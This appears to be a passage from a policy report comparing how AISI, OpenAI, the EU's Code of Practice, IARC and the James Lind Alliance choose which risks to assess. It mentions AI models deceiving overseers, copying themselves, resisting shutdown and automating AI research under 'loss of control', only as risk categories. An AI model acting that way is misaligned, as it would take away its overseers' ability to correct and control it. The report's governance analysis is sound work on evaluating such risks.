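Despite its funding, AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). AISI wrote in September 2026 that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Press reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. A British minister later confirmed that AISI was testing the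 latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

An institute in this position has a reason to avoid risks that companies would prefer it not to examine. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has ever affected AISI's choices. Either a legal right of access or a published record of why AISI chose each risk area would reduce the pressure.

### Blind spots and unexplained omissions

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects mainly that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers that someone has already named. He argues that evaluators must track risks long before they become problems, and fears that OpenAI will postpone work on some risks until it is too late.

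The research categories partly address this problem by letting OpenAI list dangers it cannot yet measure. OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy as one fifteen months before the attack on Hugging Face. Persuasion is not listed, although OpenAI says it still studies it elsewhere in the company.

Other experts have chosen differently. In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, included democratic instability among five priority threats, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. The other four were cyberattacks, misalignment, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. Disinformation and influence were also among the MIT panel's top concerns. An evaluator might therefore have caught this omission without consulting the public, by asking a second group of experts from other fields.

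A second panel might also have missed overreliance, which worried the public in 2023 but is not among OpenAI's categories or the Turing Institute's five threats. A gradual loss of skill would hardly count as instantaneous under OpenAI's criteria, and it is unknown whether people could recover the skill. Still, the public's concern is a good reason to ask whether a list limited to sudden or irreparable harm should guide the whole evaluation budget.

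The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence for consultation. OpenAI's experts had already identified the danger, and the public could not have known which runs lacked monitoring. Outside specialists might have noticed the missing monitoring if OpenAI had shown them which precautions applied to each kind of run.

Both evaluators could do more to explain what they leave out. OpenAI explained its decisions on persuasion and nuclear weapons, but its framework does not list the other risks the company considered and rejected. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI assessed overreliance and rejected it or never discussed it.

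A table would be enough if it listed, for each rejected risk, the criterion it failed, the evidence for that judgement, and what new evidence would reopen the question. For persuasion, OpenAI would have to say whether it thinks the harm is too small, too slow or too easy to repair. Researchers who disagreed would then know which claim to test.

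## The European Union's list of systemic risks

Unlike OpenAI and AISI, the European Union consulted the public on its list, publishing three drafts and inviting comments on each. The list is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, the EU's legal term for models that can perform many different tasks, such as large language models. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025. During the drafting, they reduced the number of risks that every participating company must assess from six to four. They removed discrimination from this group for legal reasons, although public benchmarks test for it far more than for most of the remaining risks.

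### What a place on the list means

The Code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024 and imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of its reach or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
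- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. The final version, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must work out how each risk could arise from its model, evaluate the model for it, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It may release the model only if it considers the risks acceptable.

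For each of the four, the company must also define measurable thresholds based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI, by contrast, tracks a risk only if a test for it exists or could be built. Because the Code names the risks first, companies have a reason to develop missing tests, but they may also be tempted to choose thresholds that are easy to measure. For loss of control, for example, it is much easier to test whether a model can copy itself to another server than whether it hides its aims.

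### Who wrote the Code and who could comment

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act's rules for these models, began with a consultation that closed in September 2024 and received 427 submissions. It then chose the chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. According to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Office selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter, and for a balance of gender and geography. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The other three groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, and governance.

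According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), about 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and in separate workshops for AI developers. They included representatives of the member states and observers from Europe and abroad. At the working group meetings in November 2024, participants could comment aloud, question the chairs and answer the chairs' questions in interactive polls.

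Participants could also respond in writing. The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, allowed two weeks for comments and received 354 responses. Respondents were asked to rate each part of the draft on a survey form, available as Communia's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). The second draft appeared on 19 December and received 336 responses by mid-January. The third followed on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March.

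This schedule left the chairs little time to consider the answers. Between the first deadline and the second draft, they had 21 days for 354 responses, or about 17 a day, while also rewriting the text. They admitted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not got to it yet.

Most respondents were organisations, and participants came from industry, academia and civil society. The chairs describe no step that used a representative sample, so the 427 submissions cannot show how widely Europeans share a concern. When the chairs explained their changes to the list, they did not say how many respondents had supported or opposed each entry.

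The repeated rounds were still valuable because respondents could see how the experts had changed the list and object before the next version. In the 2023 survey for OpenAI, only the six participants who joined the roundtable had that opportunity.

### From six risks to four

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs asked what should make a risk systemic, which risks they should add to the list first, and how they should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

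The table follows the main entries through all four versions. "Mandatory" means that every signatory must assess the risk.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
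| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory, as a separate entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | For potential consideration | An example companies must draw on |
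| Privacy | Suggested as a possible addition | For consideration | For potential consideration | An example companies must draw on |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | For consideration | For potential consideration | An example companies must draw on |

The chairs added no risks to the mandatory list after the first draft. Respondents may have proposed good candidates, but these became at most risks for companies to consider. The clearest effect of the comments on the mandatory list was that the chairs restored the name "loss of control" in the third draft, because respondents found it clearer than "loss of human oversight".

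#### The criteria and their partial removal

In the second draft, the chairs published the criteria they had used. Some came from the Act's definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm: whether it could happen quickly, set off further harms, be hard to reverse, or result from the actions of a few people. The last group was practical:

- **Coverage:** major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk.
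- **Assessable by the developer:** methods exist or "can reasonably be developed", and the developer is in a position to use them.
- **Established practice:** someone has already shown that aspects of the risk can be assessed.

The last two test feasibility and are less strict than OpenAI's "measurable" criterion because they require only that part of a risk can be assessed. Coverage is a modest check on whether the list is complete. It would reveal a widely recognised risk that the chairs had forgotten, but it counts against any risk that other organisations have also missed.

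Discrimination was still on the mandatory list when the chairs published these criteria, so they evidently thought it met them. In the third draft they removed the practical criteria, explaining that these might change and might depend on the company. Removing them was sensible in a legal document, since a company with poor testing methods could otherwise argue that a risk did not apply to it. Without them, readers can no longer tell how much feasibility influenced the choice of the final four risks.

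#### What happened to automated AI research

The first draft listed automated AI research as a separate risk because it could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. A month later, the chairs merged it with loss of human oversight. They did not explain why in their note on the changes.

The merger changed the entry's meaning. In the final text, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. One possible cause is a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Suppose a company's models do half of its research under human supervision, doubling the pace of research. The first draft clearly covered this case, but the final entry may not, because people still supervise and control the models. The company could still develop dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready, which is why OpenAI tracks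 self-improvement separately.

A company also has more freedom in how it tests a merged entry. It could base all its loss-of-control scenarios on a model that deceives its overseers and not test automated AI research at all. The Code limits this freedom somewhat by including automating AI research in a list of 14 capabilities that companies should treat as potential sources of risk. A separate entry for automated AI research would have required its own threshold.

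#### What manipulation came to mean

Manipulation stayed on the list, but the entry became narrower. The first draft also covered large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". By March 2025 the entry covered only the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, especially over long conversations. The final version again includes the distortion of beliefs and mentions harm to democratic processes.

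The first draft would have covered a chatbot that mistakenly gives millions of people the same wrong answer, but the final entry is about strategic influence and hardly covers such a case. Companies should still consider a tendency to produce misinformation as a possible source of other risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, so even the narrower entry goes further than that framework.

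The first two drafts listed "human agency", people's ability to make their own choices, among the things that further systemic risks might damage, but the corresponding lists in the third draft and the final text omit it. The final list of examples includes public mental health, which could cover emotional dependence on chatbots. None of the examples clearly covers other forms of overreliance, such as a doctor slowly losing the ability to diagnose without AI.

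### Why discrimination lost its place

The second draft had covered large-scale illegal discrimination caused by a model's own tendencies, for instance when organisations use the model to automate important decisions. It excluded deliberate misuse. The chairs were concerned that one model's biases could spread to many products. If 50 employers screen applicants with tools built on the same model, all 50 may unfairly reject the same person.

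In March 2025 the chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". They wrote in the European Commission's third draft that they wanted the mandatory list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They still considered the risks they had removed serious, but thought other laws dealt better with some of them.

The Centre for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, replied within a week. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examines each law the chairs mentioned.

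| Law | CDT's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's rules for AI systems | They cover only some products, and a product's maker has to manage only risks that it can reduce through design or technical information |
| General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law | Whether it applies to a given model depends on a case-by-case assessment |
| Digital Services Act | Its risk assessments bind only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
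| Digital Markets Act | It binds only companies designated as "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights |

The first objection is the most convincing. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot retrain that model, and under the third draft it would have received little information about how the developer had trained and tested the model. The law would make this company responsible for finding bias that the developer is better able to remove.

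The chairs' other argument, which is harder to answer, is that the Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" the most advanced capabilities, and older and smaller models discriminate too. CDT replies that the Act also refers to a model's reach, and that recital 110, an official explanatory passage, names harmful bias and discrimination as examples. In its view, a biased model that thousands of products depend on creates a systemic risk even if the bias itself is ordinary.

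CDT also argues that discrimination can meet the chairs' own test. It cites research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but also showed more prejudice against its speakers. This evidence is useful because it links a harm to growing capability, but it concerns one kind of prejudice, and a risk that grows with capability is not necessarily specific to the most capable models.

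Both readings of the Act seem defensible. The chairs' reading follows the wording of the definition closely, but they did not apply it consistently. Their third draft included large-scale fraud under harmful manipulation, although criminals can already commit fraud with modest AI models or without AI.

#### Objections from civil society and legislators

Sixteen organisations and individuals then signed CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission. They included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, Avaaz and the children's rights group 5Rights. They objected that the third draft had replaced an investigation of risks with "an optional risk selection process". Outside assessors would look only at the risks a company had selected, so they could not correct an omission.

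The signatories also answered the claim that risks to fundamental rights are easier to see in finished products than in models. They pointed out that these risks can depend on how a developer trains and adjusts the model, and that the Act makes developers responsible for systemic risks even if other companies also have duties.

The letter had the support of legislators who negotiated the Act, including its lead negotiators in the European Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council. They had written to the Commission on 25 March to argue against narrowing the definition. Their view deserves weight as evidence of what the legislators intended, but a court would start with the Act's text.

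#### What changed in the final text

The final Code kept discrimination off the mandatory list but made it harder for companies to ignore. Under the third draft, companies were to take the optional risks into account "as appropriate". They now compile a list of possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, threats to privacy, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic.

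A company can therefore list discrimination in the first step and drop it in the third because it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Code treats that specificity as essential, but treats a risk's growth with the model's reach as only a "contributing" characteristic. It did not adopt CDT's main proposal, which was to give reach much more weight.

The chairs did add a new source of risk: capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". They also cited disregard for these rights as an example of how a model can be misaligned with human values. These additions fit what the critics asked for, but the chairs do not say whether the letters prompted them.

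In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs urged the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had evidently not changed their reading of the law in response to the objections.

An evaluator outside the EU should be careful about copying the four risks. The chairs decided that discrimination did not belong on this legal list, partly because other laws exist. They did not find it unimportant, implausible or impossible to test, so a national institute that does not work under the AI Act would have to make its own decision about it.

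### Complaints about industry's access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, claim that large technology companies weakened the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, they found that nearly half the organisations invited to the workshops for AI developers were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. The groups say that about 350 organisations from civil society, academia and European business had fewer opportunities to take part and learned little about what happened in those workshops.

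Google made the opposite complaint, that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the developers. Both complaints could be justified, because developers were a small minority of the 1,000 participants but had their own meetings with the people writing the text.

The Commission maintains that everyone had equal opportunities to take part. In December 2024, it promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops with all participants. When it released the third draft, it announced that the chairs planned more workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The chairs had already taken discrimination off the mandatory list, so these workshops could not influence that decision before it was made public.

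Meeting developers separately made good practical sense because they know which tests they can run and would have to carry out the Code, so the meetings do not prove that companies determined the list. But the chairs, quoted in the joint letter, also explained that in the third draft they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already use. According to the signatories, only one of the company frameworks that the chairs cited seriously addresses human rights and child sexual abuse material.

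Even without improper pressure, starting from company practice could have led to a list much like the final one, because companies had mostly written their frameworks around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A consultation can correct this bias only if its organisers are willing to add something companies don't yet do, and the developers' workshops were not the best place to find it.

A public record of requested changes would help to settle such disputes. For each request to add, move or remove a risk, the chairs could have published how many companies, civil society groups and academics made it, and explained why they accepted or rejected it. Much of this information already existed, because the survey had collected ratings of each part of the first draft.

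### The €9.08 million tender

The AI Office also needs tests of its own to check what companies report. In spring 2025, before the Code was final, it announced a tender worth €9,080,000 for outside help with assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models. The tender has six lots, which are separate contracts that organisations can bid for:

| Lot | Subject | On the Code's final mandatory list? |
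|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Yes |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Yes |
| 3 | Loss of control | Yes |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Yes |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | No |
| 6 | Software and infrastructure for evaluating AI agents | Not a risk |

According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, the AI Office wants the first five lots to cover workshops on risk modelling, evaluation tools, a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments, and ongoing monitoring of the risks. The contractor for the sixth lot is to provide a common system for running many different benchmarks.

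Participants in the risk-modelling workshops map pathways to harm, as AISI's staff do. For cyber offence, they might trace the path from a newly discovered software flaw to a power cut and ask at which steps an AI system would make a difference. This shows whether the risk is plausible and which capabilities matter, while building the tools shows whether a valid test is feasible. An evaluator should hold the workshops first, because they may reveal that an available benchmark measures a step at which attackers need no help.

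The first four lots of the tender match the third draft of the Code, but neither document produced the other. The AI Office announced the tender while the chairs were still writing the Code, and the lot on sociotechnical risks goes beyond the chairs' mandatory list. Sociotechnical risks arise from how people and institutions use a technology. They could include discrimination and overreliance, depending on how the AI Office and its contractor define the work.

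That lot could matter for the risks that the chairs left out. If it produces a sound test for discrimination, the AI Office will be able to examine models for it even though the Code does not require every company to do so. A regulator can pay to study risks that it does not require companies to assess, because spending public money on a risk needs less legal justification than imposing a duty. The results may later justify such a duty.

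The sum is small for this task. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million. At $100 an hour, a human baseline for 30 tasks of 160 hours each, with three attempts per task, would cost $1.44 million and could use up most of a lot's budget before anyone had tested a model. Contractors will probably have to rely on shorter tasks or existing tests. AISI's annual budget is roughly eight times the value of the whole tender, although AISI has no law to enforce.

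How the AI Office divides the money matters as much as the total. Automated AI research falls under loss of control, so it has to share one funding lot with deception, self-replication and resistance to shutdown. If it had its own entry on the list, the case for funding it separately would have been stronger.

### Keeping the list up to date

The chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and other stakeholders. They also recommended letting the Commission make emergency changes in rare and exceptional cases. Two years is a long time between reviews of a list of AI risks. In July 2025 the chairs named OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models on the market, and fourteen months later OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks.

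Companies that have signed the Code must review their own safety frameworks more often, at least once a year, and sooner if, for instance, a serious incident suggests that the frameworks are inadequate. They must also search again for further systemic risks as part of each full assessment before a release. A new risk can therefore enter a company's assessment without a change to the Code, provided that the company recognises it.

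The Code suggests using both expert and public input to find such risks. Companies can interview experts or convene panels. They can also use surveys, community consultations and interviews with lay people to learn how models affect the public, especially vulnerable groups. These methods are only examples, listed alongside web searches and literature reviews, so a company may follow the Code without consulting the public. Requiring at least one form of public consultation for each new generation of models would be a modest change, and companies could share the findings to limit the cost.

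The AI Office also has trouble noticing new risks. The chairs wrote that its staff were excellent but constantly faced urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following the latest AI developments and considering what they meant for the office. They called for a dedicated foresight unit, and for expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to 200.

The chairs wrote the Code for about five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's training-compute threshold within a few years. If the Commission does not raise the threshold or find another way to identify the most advanced models, its staff will have less time for the ones most likely to pose new dangers.

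A scientific panel of independent experts can do some of this work. Under the Act, it can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risks even if it was trained with less computation than the threshold. The Code also requires companies to consider relevant information from the panel when they look for risks beyond the four it lists. The panel could therefore draw companies' attention to a neglected risk, such as supervised but very fast AI research, without waiting for a revision of the Code.

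The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, almost a year after the Code was finished. The panel has since put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its meeting on 23 November 2026 was meant to scope its first work. There is also a call for experts on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company. Embedded evaluators could observe models during development. The attack on Hugging Face took place at that stage, and AISI now sees some of the largest gaps in testing there.

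The panel adds expertise but does not make up for the lack of representative public input. It could ask for such input while it is still defining its work, for example by having a representative sample of Europeans compare the four mandatory risks with discrimination, privacy and loss of human agency. The answers would help the AI Office decide what to study under the heading of sociotechnical risks, though they would not settle what the Act means by "systemic".

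## How the World Health Organization's cancer agency chooses what to assess

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), assesses whether substances and other exposures can cause cancer. About every five years, it invites anyone to nominate candidates for assessment and asks a group of scientists to sort them by priority. In 2024 the scientists gave high priority to about 120 "agents", IARC's term for anything that might cause cancer, from a virus to an occupation. IARC has recently assessed about three agents per meeting, so even with three meetings a year it would assess only about 45 in five years and would still have to choose among the high-priority agents.

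For each assessment, a working group of scientists reviews published studies and places the agent in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), 2A (probably carcinogenic), 2B (possibly carcinogenic) or 3 (not classifiable). The classification reflects how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. Classifying an agent this way is similar to judging whether an AI risk is plausible.

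Guha, Guyton and colleagues (2016), in *Prioritizing Chemicals for Risk Assessment Using Chemoinformatics*, reported that IARC had assessed nearly 1,000 agents since 1971. To help IARC choose among pesticides alone, they screened nearly 6,000 chemical structures.

### From nominations to a list

IARC accepts nominations of chemicals, occupations, infections, lifestyle factors and anything else that people suspect of causing cancer. Nominators fill in one form per agent and declare their interests. The call for the 2025–2029 list ran from March to 30 November 2023, and IARC received 151 unique nominations (IARC, 2024). Agents left over from the previous list brought the total to more than 200.

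IARC counts unique agents, so a campaign that nominates the same chemical 100 times adds only one entry. The public takes no part in the sorting, whereas patients and clinicians rank the candidates together in some medical research.

IARC supplements the call with automated searches of scientific literature and databases. The searches show how much research exists on each candidate and which chemicals have similar structures, so they can identify related chemicals that nobody nominated.

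The advisory group that sorted the nominations had 28 scientists from 22 countries and met in Lyon in March 2024. It examined each candidate by type of evidence and type of agent. *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs* (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024) presents the results. The Monographs are IARC's published assessments.

IARC checks for conflicts of interest before it officially invites anyone. According to its *List of Participants* (2024), prospective members had to declare their employment, consulting, research funding and relevant public statements, and IARC reviewed these declarations again when the meeting opened. It also published the interests of the two observers. CropLife International, a pesticide industry association, paid for one of them to travel and attend. Before the 2019 meeting, IARC asked outsiders not to lobby participants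 and warned that it would publicly disclose any attempt to influence the meeting (*List of Participants*, 2019).

Such rules are easier to apply to money than to scientific opinions. Microwave News' *IARC Report on Recommended Monographs* (2024) reports that one IARC staff member at the meeting had argued for more than a decade that IARC was wrong to classify radiofrequency radiation, which mobile phones emit, as possibly carcinogenic. The advisory group still made reassessing this radiation a high priority. A panel with a mix of views seems to protect against strong opinions better than excluding everyone who has expressed one.

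### What high priority means

The advisory group considered whether people are exposed to the agent today and whether the available evidence could support a new or updated assessment. Relevant evidence can come from studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in animals, or research on mechanisms, such as whether a chemical damages DNA. For an agent that IARC has never assessed, any one of these can be enough. For an agent it has already assessed, the group considered whether new evidence might change the classification.

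Counting the entries in the group's published tables gives these totals:

| Advice for 2025–2029 | Agents |
|---|---|
| High priority, ready in the first half of the period | 89 |
| High priority, advised for the second half | 31 |
| Medium priority | 17 |
| No priority: no evidence of exposure, or not an external exposure | 6 |
| No priority: evidence does not appear to support a first classification | 49 |
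| No priority: evidence does not appear to support a changed classification | 26 |
| **Total** | **218** |

More than half the candidates are in the top tier, partly because neither criterion measures the size of the harm. An agent can qualify whether exposure is widespread or narrow, so proquinazid, a little-known fungicide, has the same priority as tobacco smoke. IARC considers public health importance later, when it picks agents from the list, but it does not rank the 120 agents, so outsiders can't predict which it will choose.

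WHO headquarters also has to agree that an assessment would not duplicate or contradict other WHO work (IARC, 2019). An agent can therefore meet both scientific criteria and still have its assessment delayed for an administrative reason.

The advisory group was more open about what it rejected than OpenAI is in its framework. It listed all 81 agents it gave no priority and grouped them by reason, so a critic knows whether to look for evidence of exposure or evidence of cancer. It gave obesity high priority but recorded that a minority thought IARC should not assess it because it is not an external agent.

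### What the dates tell readers

In 2019 the advisory group labeled each high-priority agent "ready for evaluation within 2.5 years" or within five years. In 2024 it instead marked 31 of the high-priority agents for evaluation from July 2027 onward, in the second half of the five-year period.

These dates depend on more than when enough studies will exist. The 31 include all ten nominated agents that IARC already places in Group 1, among them asbestos, tobacco smoke and outdoor air pollution. Scientists have studied these for decades. A new assessment would look for other types of cancer they cause, which is probably less urgent than deciding whether a new chemical causes cancer at all. The same mark covers at least two situations, "not enough evidence yet" and "less urgent", and a reader cannot always tell which one applies.

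The dates also do not commit IARC to a schedule. Its four meetings from mid-2025 to June 2026 covered 12 agents: three viruses, three pesticides, three industrial chemicals and three phthalates, which make plastics flexible. IARC plans to assess cannabis smoking in November 2026, then lead and cadmium in October 2027, with no meeting in between (IARC, 2026). Unless it adds one, it will have assessed at most 12 of the 89 agents by the middle of the period.

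IARC also departs from the suggested order. The advisory group had marked cannabis smoking for the second half of the period, so IARC will assess it more than seven months early. IARC also chose cadmium, which is in none of the group's tiers. It already classifies cadmium as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), and the advisory group recommended checking all 128 Group 1 agents for further types of cancer, which may explain the choice. IARC's rules also let it consider urgent nominations at any time.

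### Acrylonitrile and microplastics

One successful nomination was acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, synthetic rubber and fibres. IARC first reviewed it in 1979, classified it as probably carcinogenic in 1987, and downgraded it to possibly carcinogenic in 1999 because later studies had not confirmed early signs of cancer in workers.

By 2019 the advisory group had more evidence, including a large study that accounted well for smoking and linked acrylonitrile to lung cancer, although some studies of exposed workers had found no such link. More animal studies had found tumours, and there was evidence of genetic damage in workers. The group gave acrylonitrile high priority and judged that it would be ready to assess within 2.5 years.

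A working group assessed acrylonitrile in June 2024, more than five years after the advisory group met. AIHA's *IARC* (2025), a news item from an American association for workplace health, reports that acrylonitrile is now in Group 1 because it causes lung cancer. The advisory group was right that the evidence could change the classification, but its estimate of readiness did little to predict when the assessment would take place.

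High priority does not predict a classification in Group 1. The three phthalates also had high priority, but in June 2026 IARC classified them only as possibly carcinogenic because the evidence from people was inadequate. The advisory group had judged that there was enough research to review, not that the chemicals were dangerous.

In 2024, the advisory group gave no priority to microplastics and nanoplastics, which are tiny particles of plastic. It accepted that people are exposed to them but concluded that the existing evidence did not appear to support a first classification. This does not mean that the particles are safe, and IARC could reconsider them before 2029 if compelling new evidence appeared.

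Berrington de González and colleagues give the same brief reason for microplastics as for 48 other candidates, including social isolation and artificially sweetened drinks. A research funder would need more detail, such as whether the main gap is in long-term studies of people or in ways of measuring exposure. IARC's full reports are more useful because they review the evidence for each agent separately.

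The second criterion favours agents that researchers have already studied. If nobody funds work on microplastics, the next advisory group will have the same reason to pass over them. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable has a similar effect.

### What happened to the 2020–2024 list

The 2019 advisory group sorted more than 170 candidates and gave high priority to more than 50 entries. These examples show what happened to some of them:

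| Rated high in 2019 | Ready within | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, cobalt, 1,1,1-trichloroethane (a solvent) | 2.5 years | Assessments in print by March 2024 |
| Methyleugenol and isoeugenol (flavourings) | 5 years | Results published in July 2023 |
| PFOA (an industrial chemical that persists in the environment) | 2.5 years | Results published in November 2023 |
| Talc, acrylonitrile | 2.5 years | Assessed in June 2024 |
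| Hydrochlorothiazide (a blood pressure drug) | 2.5 years | Assessed in November 2024 |
| Vinclozolin (a fungicide) | 2.5 years | High again in 2024, assessed in late 2025 |
| Coal dust, metallic nickel | 2.5 years | Not assessed by March 2024, high again |
| Radiofrequency radiation | 5 years | High again, advised for the second half of 2025–2029 |
| Malaria | 2.5 years | No priority in 2024 |

Most of what IARC assessed came from the list, but it did not assess many of the list's entries. At least 37 of the entries rated high in 2019 were candidates again in 2024, in the same or a closely related form. IARC also did not follow the order of the dates, since it assessed the two flavourings before talc and acrylonitrile. It also assessed tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, although the drug had no entry in the 2019 report.

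The advisory groups sometimes disagreed with each other. Of the 37 repeated entries, 29 were rated high again, two dropped to medium, and six, including malaria, dietary salt and poor oral hygiene, received no priority. Either new results from the five years between reviews had weakened the case for assessing these eight entries, or a panel with partly different members judged similar evidence more strictly. The published summary does not explain the changes. A short note beside each one would show readers whether the evidence had changed or only the panel's judgement.

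The list nevertheless seems to have influenced IARC's work. In 2024 the advisory group pointed out that IARC had assessed no infectious agents since 2012 and no pesticides since 2015. Ten high-priority recommendations had accumulated for infectious agents and 19 for pesticides. IARC assessed three viruses in 2025 and then three pesticides. *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin (2025)* records that 22 scientists from 12 countries took part in the pesticide assessment, which ended within 20 months of the advisory group's meeting. The group's criticism may not have been the only reason for these choices, but outsiders can compare its advice with what IARC did afterwards, whereas the 2023 survey for OpenAI left no comparable record.

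### What an AI evaluator could adopt

An AI evaluator could copy IARC's nomination form almost unchanged. Anyone could describe one risk per form, say who it might harm, attach any evidence and declare any conflicts of interest. Experts would then merge duplicates and publish a decision on every nomination. The evaluator should accept urgent nominations at any time, as IARC does, because a dangerous new capability may appear just after the call for nominations closes.

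Expert sorting also transfers well, but IARC's criteria are too narrow for AI. They leave out how bad the harm would be, and they produce a top tier far larger than IARC can assess. An evaluator that can complete 12 evaluations a year should give about 12 risks the highest priority for that year rather than 40, keep a few in reserve, and explain its choices.

A readiness date would be useful for risks that nobody can yet test, provided that the evaluator also names the obstacle, such as a lack of access to a model or of a valid measure. The evaluator should keep this date separate from the planned test date, because the two can be years apart. IARC's advisory group considered the evidence on acrylonitrile nearly ready in 2019, but the assessment took place in 2024.

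The agency's timescale would not suit a list of AI models. Acrylonitrile is the same molecule today as in 1979, so decades of research on exposed workers could contribute to a single conclusion. Developers replace AI models within months, and the result for one model may not hold for the next, so a five-year list of models to test would soon be out of date. The list should instead name capabilities and risk areas, with tests that evaluators can repeat on each new model.

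AI evaluators can often produce evidence faster than cancer researchers can. A standard animal study of cancer exposes rodents for about two years, and studies of people can take decades, whereas many AI tests take days or weeks to run once they are built. IARC mostly waits for other scientists to publish the studies it needs, but an AI evaluator can often commission a missing test itself. It can therefore treat a readiness date as a target, with a budget and a person responsible for meeting it.

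Evaluators also can't always wait for the kind of evidence IARC values most. Studies of cancer in people are possible only after some of them have fallen ill. Evaluators could similarly study overreliance by following users and looking for early harm, but they need evidence from tests about AI-assisted biological attacks before anyone attempts one.

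## Patients and clinicians ranking together: the James Lind Alliance

Anyone can nominate a substance to IARC, but only scientists sort the nominations. At the James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit programme founded in 2004, patients, their carers and clinicians (health and social care professionals of all kinds) do the ranking together in "priority setting partnerships". Each partnership agrees on the ten most important unanswered questions about one condition or area of care. There have been more than 200 partnerships so far, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026). Patients and carers have an equal say with clinicians, but only a minority of the questions they choose have led to funded research.

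### From an open survey to a shortlist

The James Lind Alliance (2021) describes its method in a guidebook. A steering group of about 12 patients, carers and clinicians runs each partnership, and an independent adviser trained by the Alliance chairs the group. Researchers may join the group but can vote on priorities only if they also treat patients. Drug companies may not take part or pay for the work. The Alliance reasons that researchers and drug companies already have other ways to influence research.

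The steering group runs a survey, usually for two to three months. The survey asks people what matters to them about the condition, because asking for "research questions" might put them off. Many reply with a story or a complaint. An information specialist, who typically works 20 to 30 days on a partnership, groups similar replies and rewrites each group as one question. A public spreadsheet links every question to the original replies.

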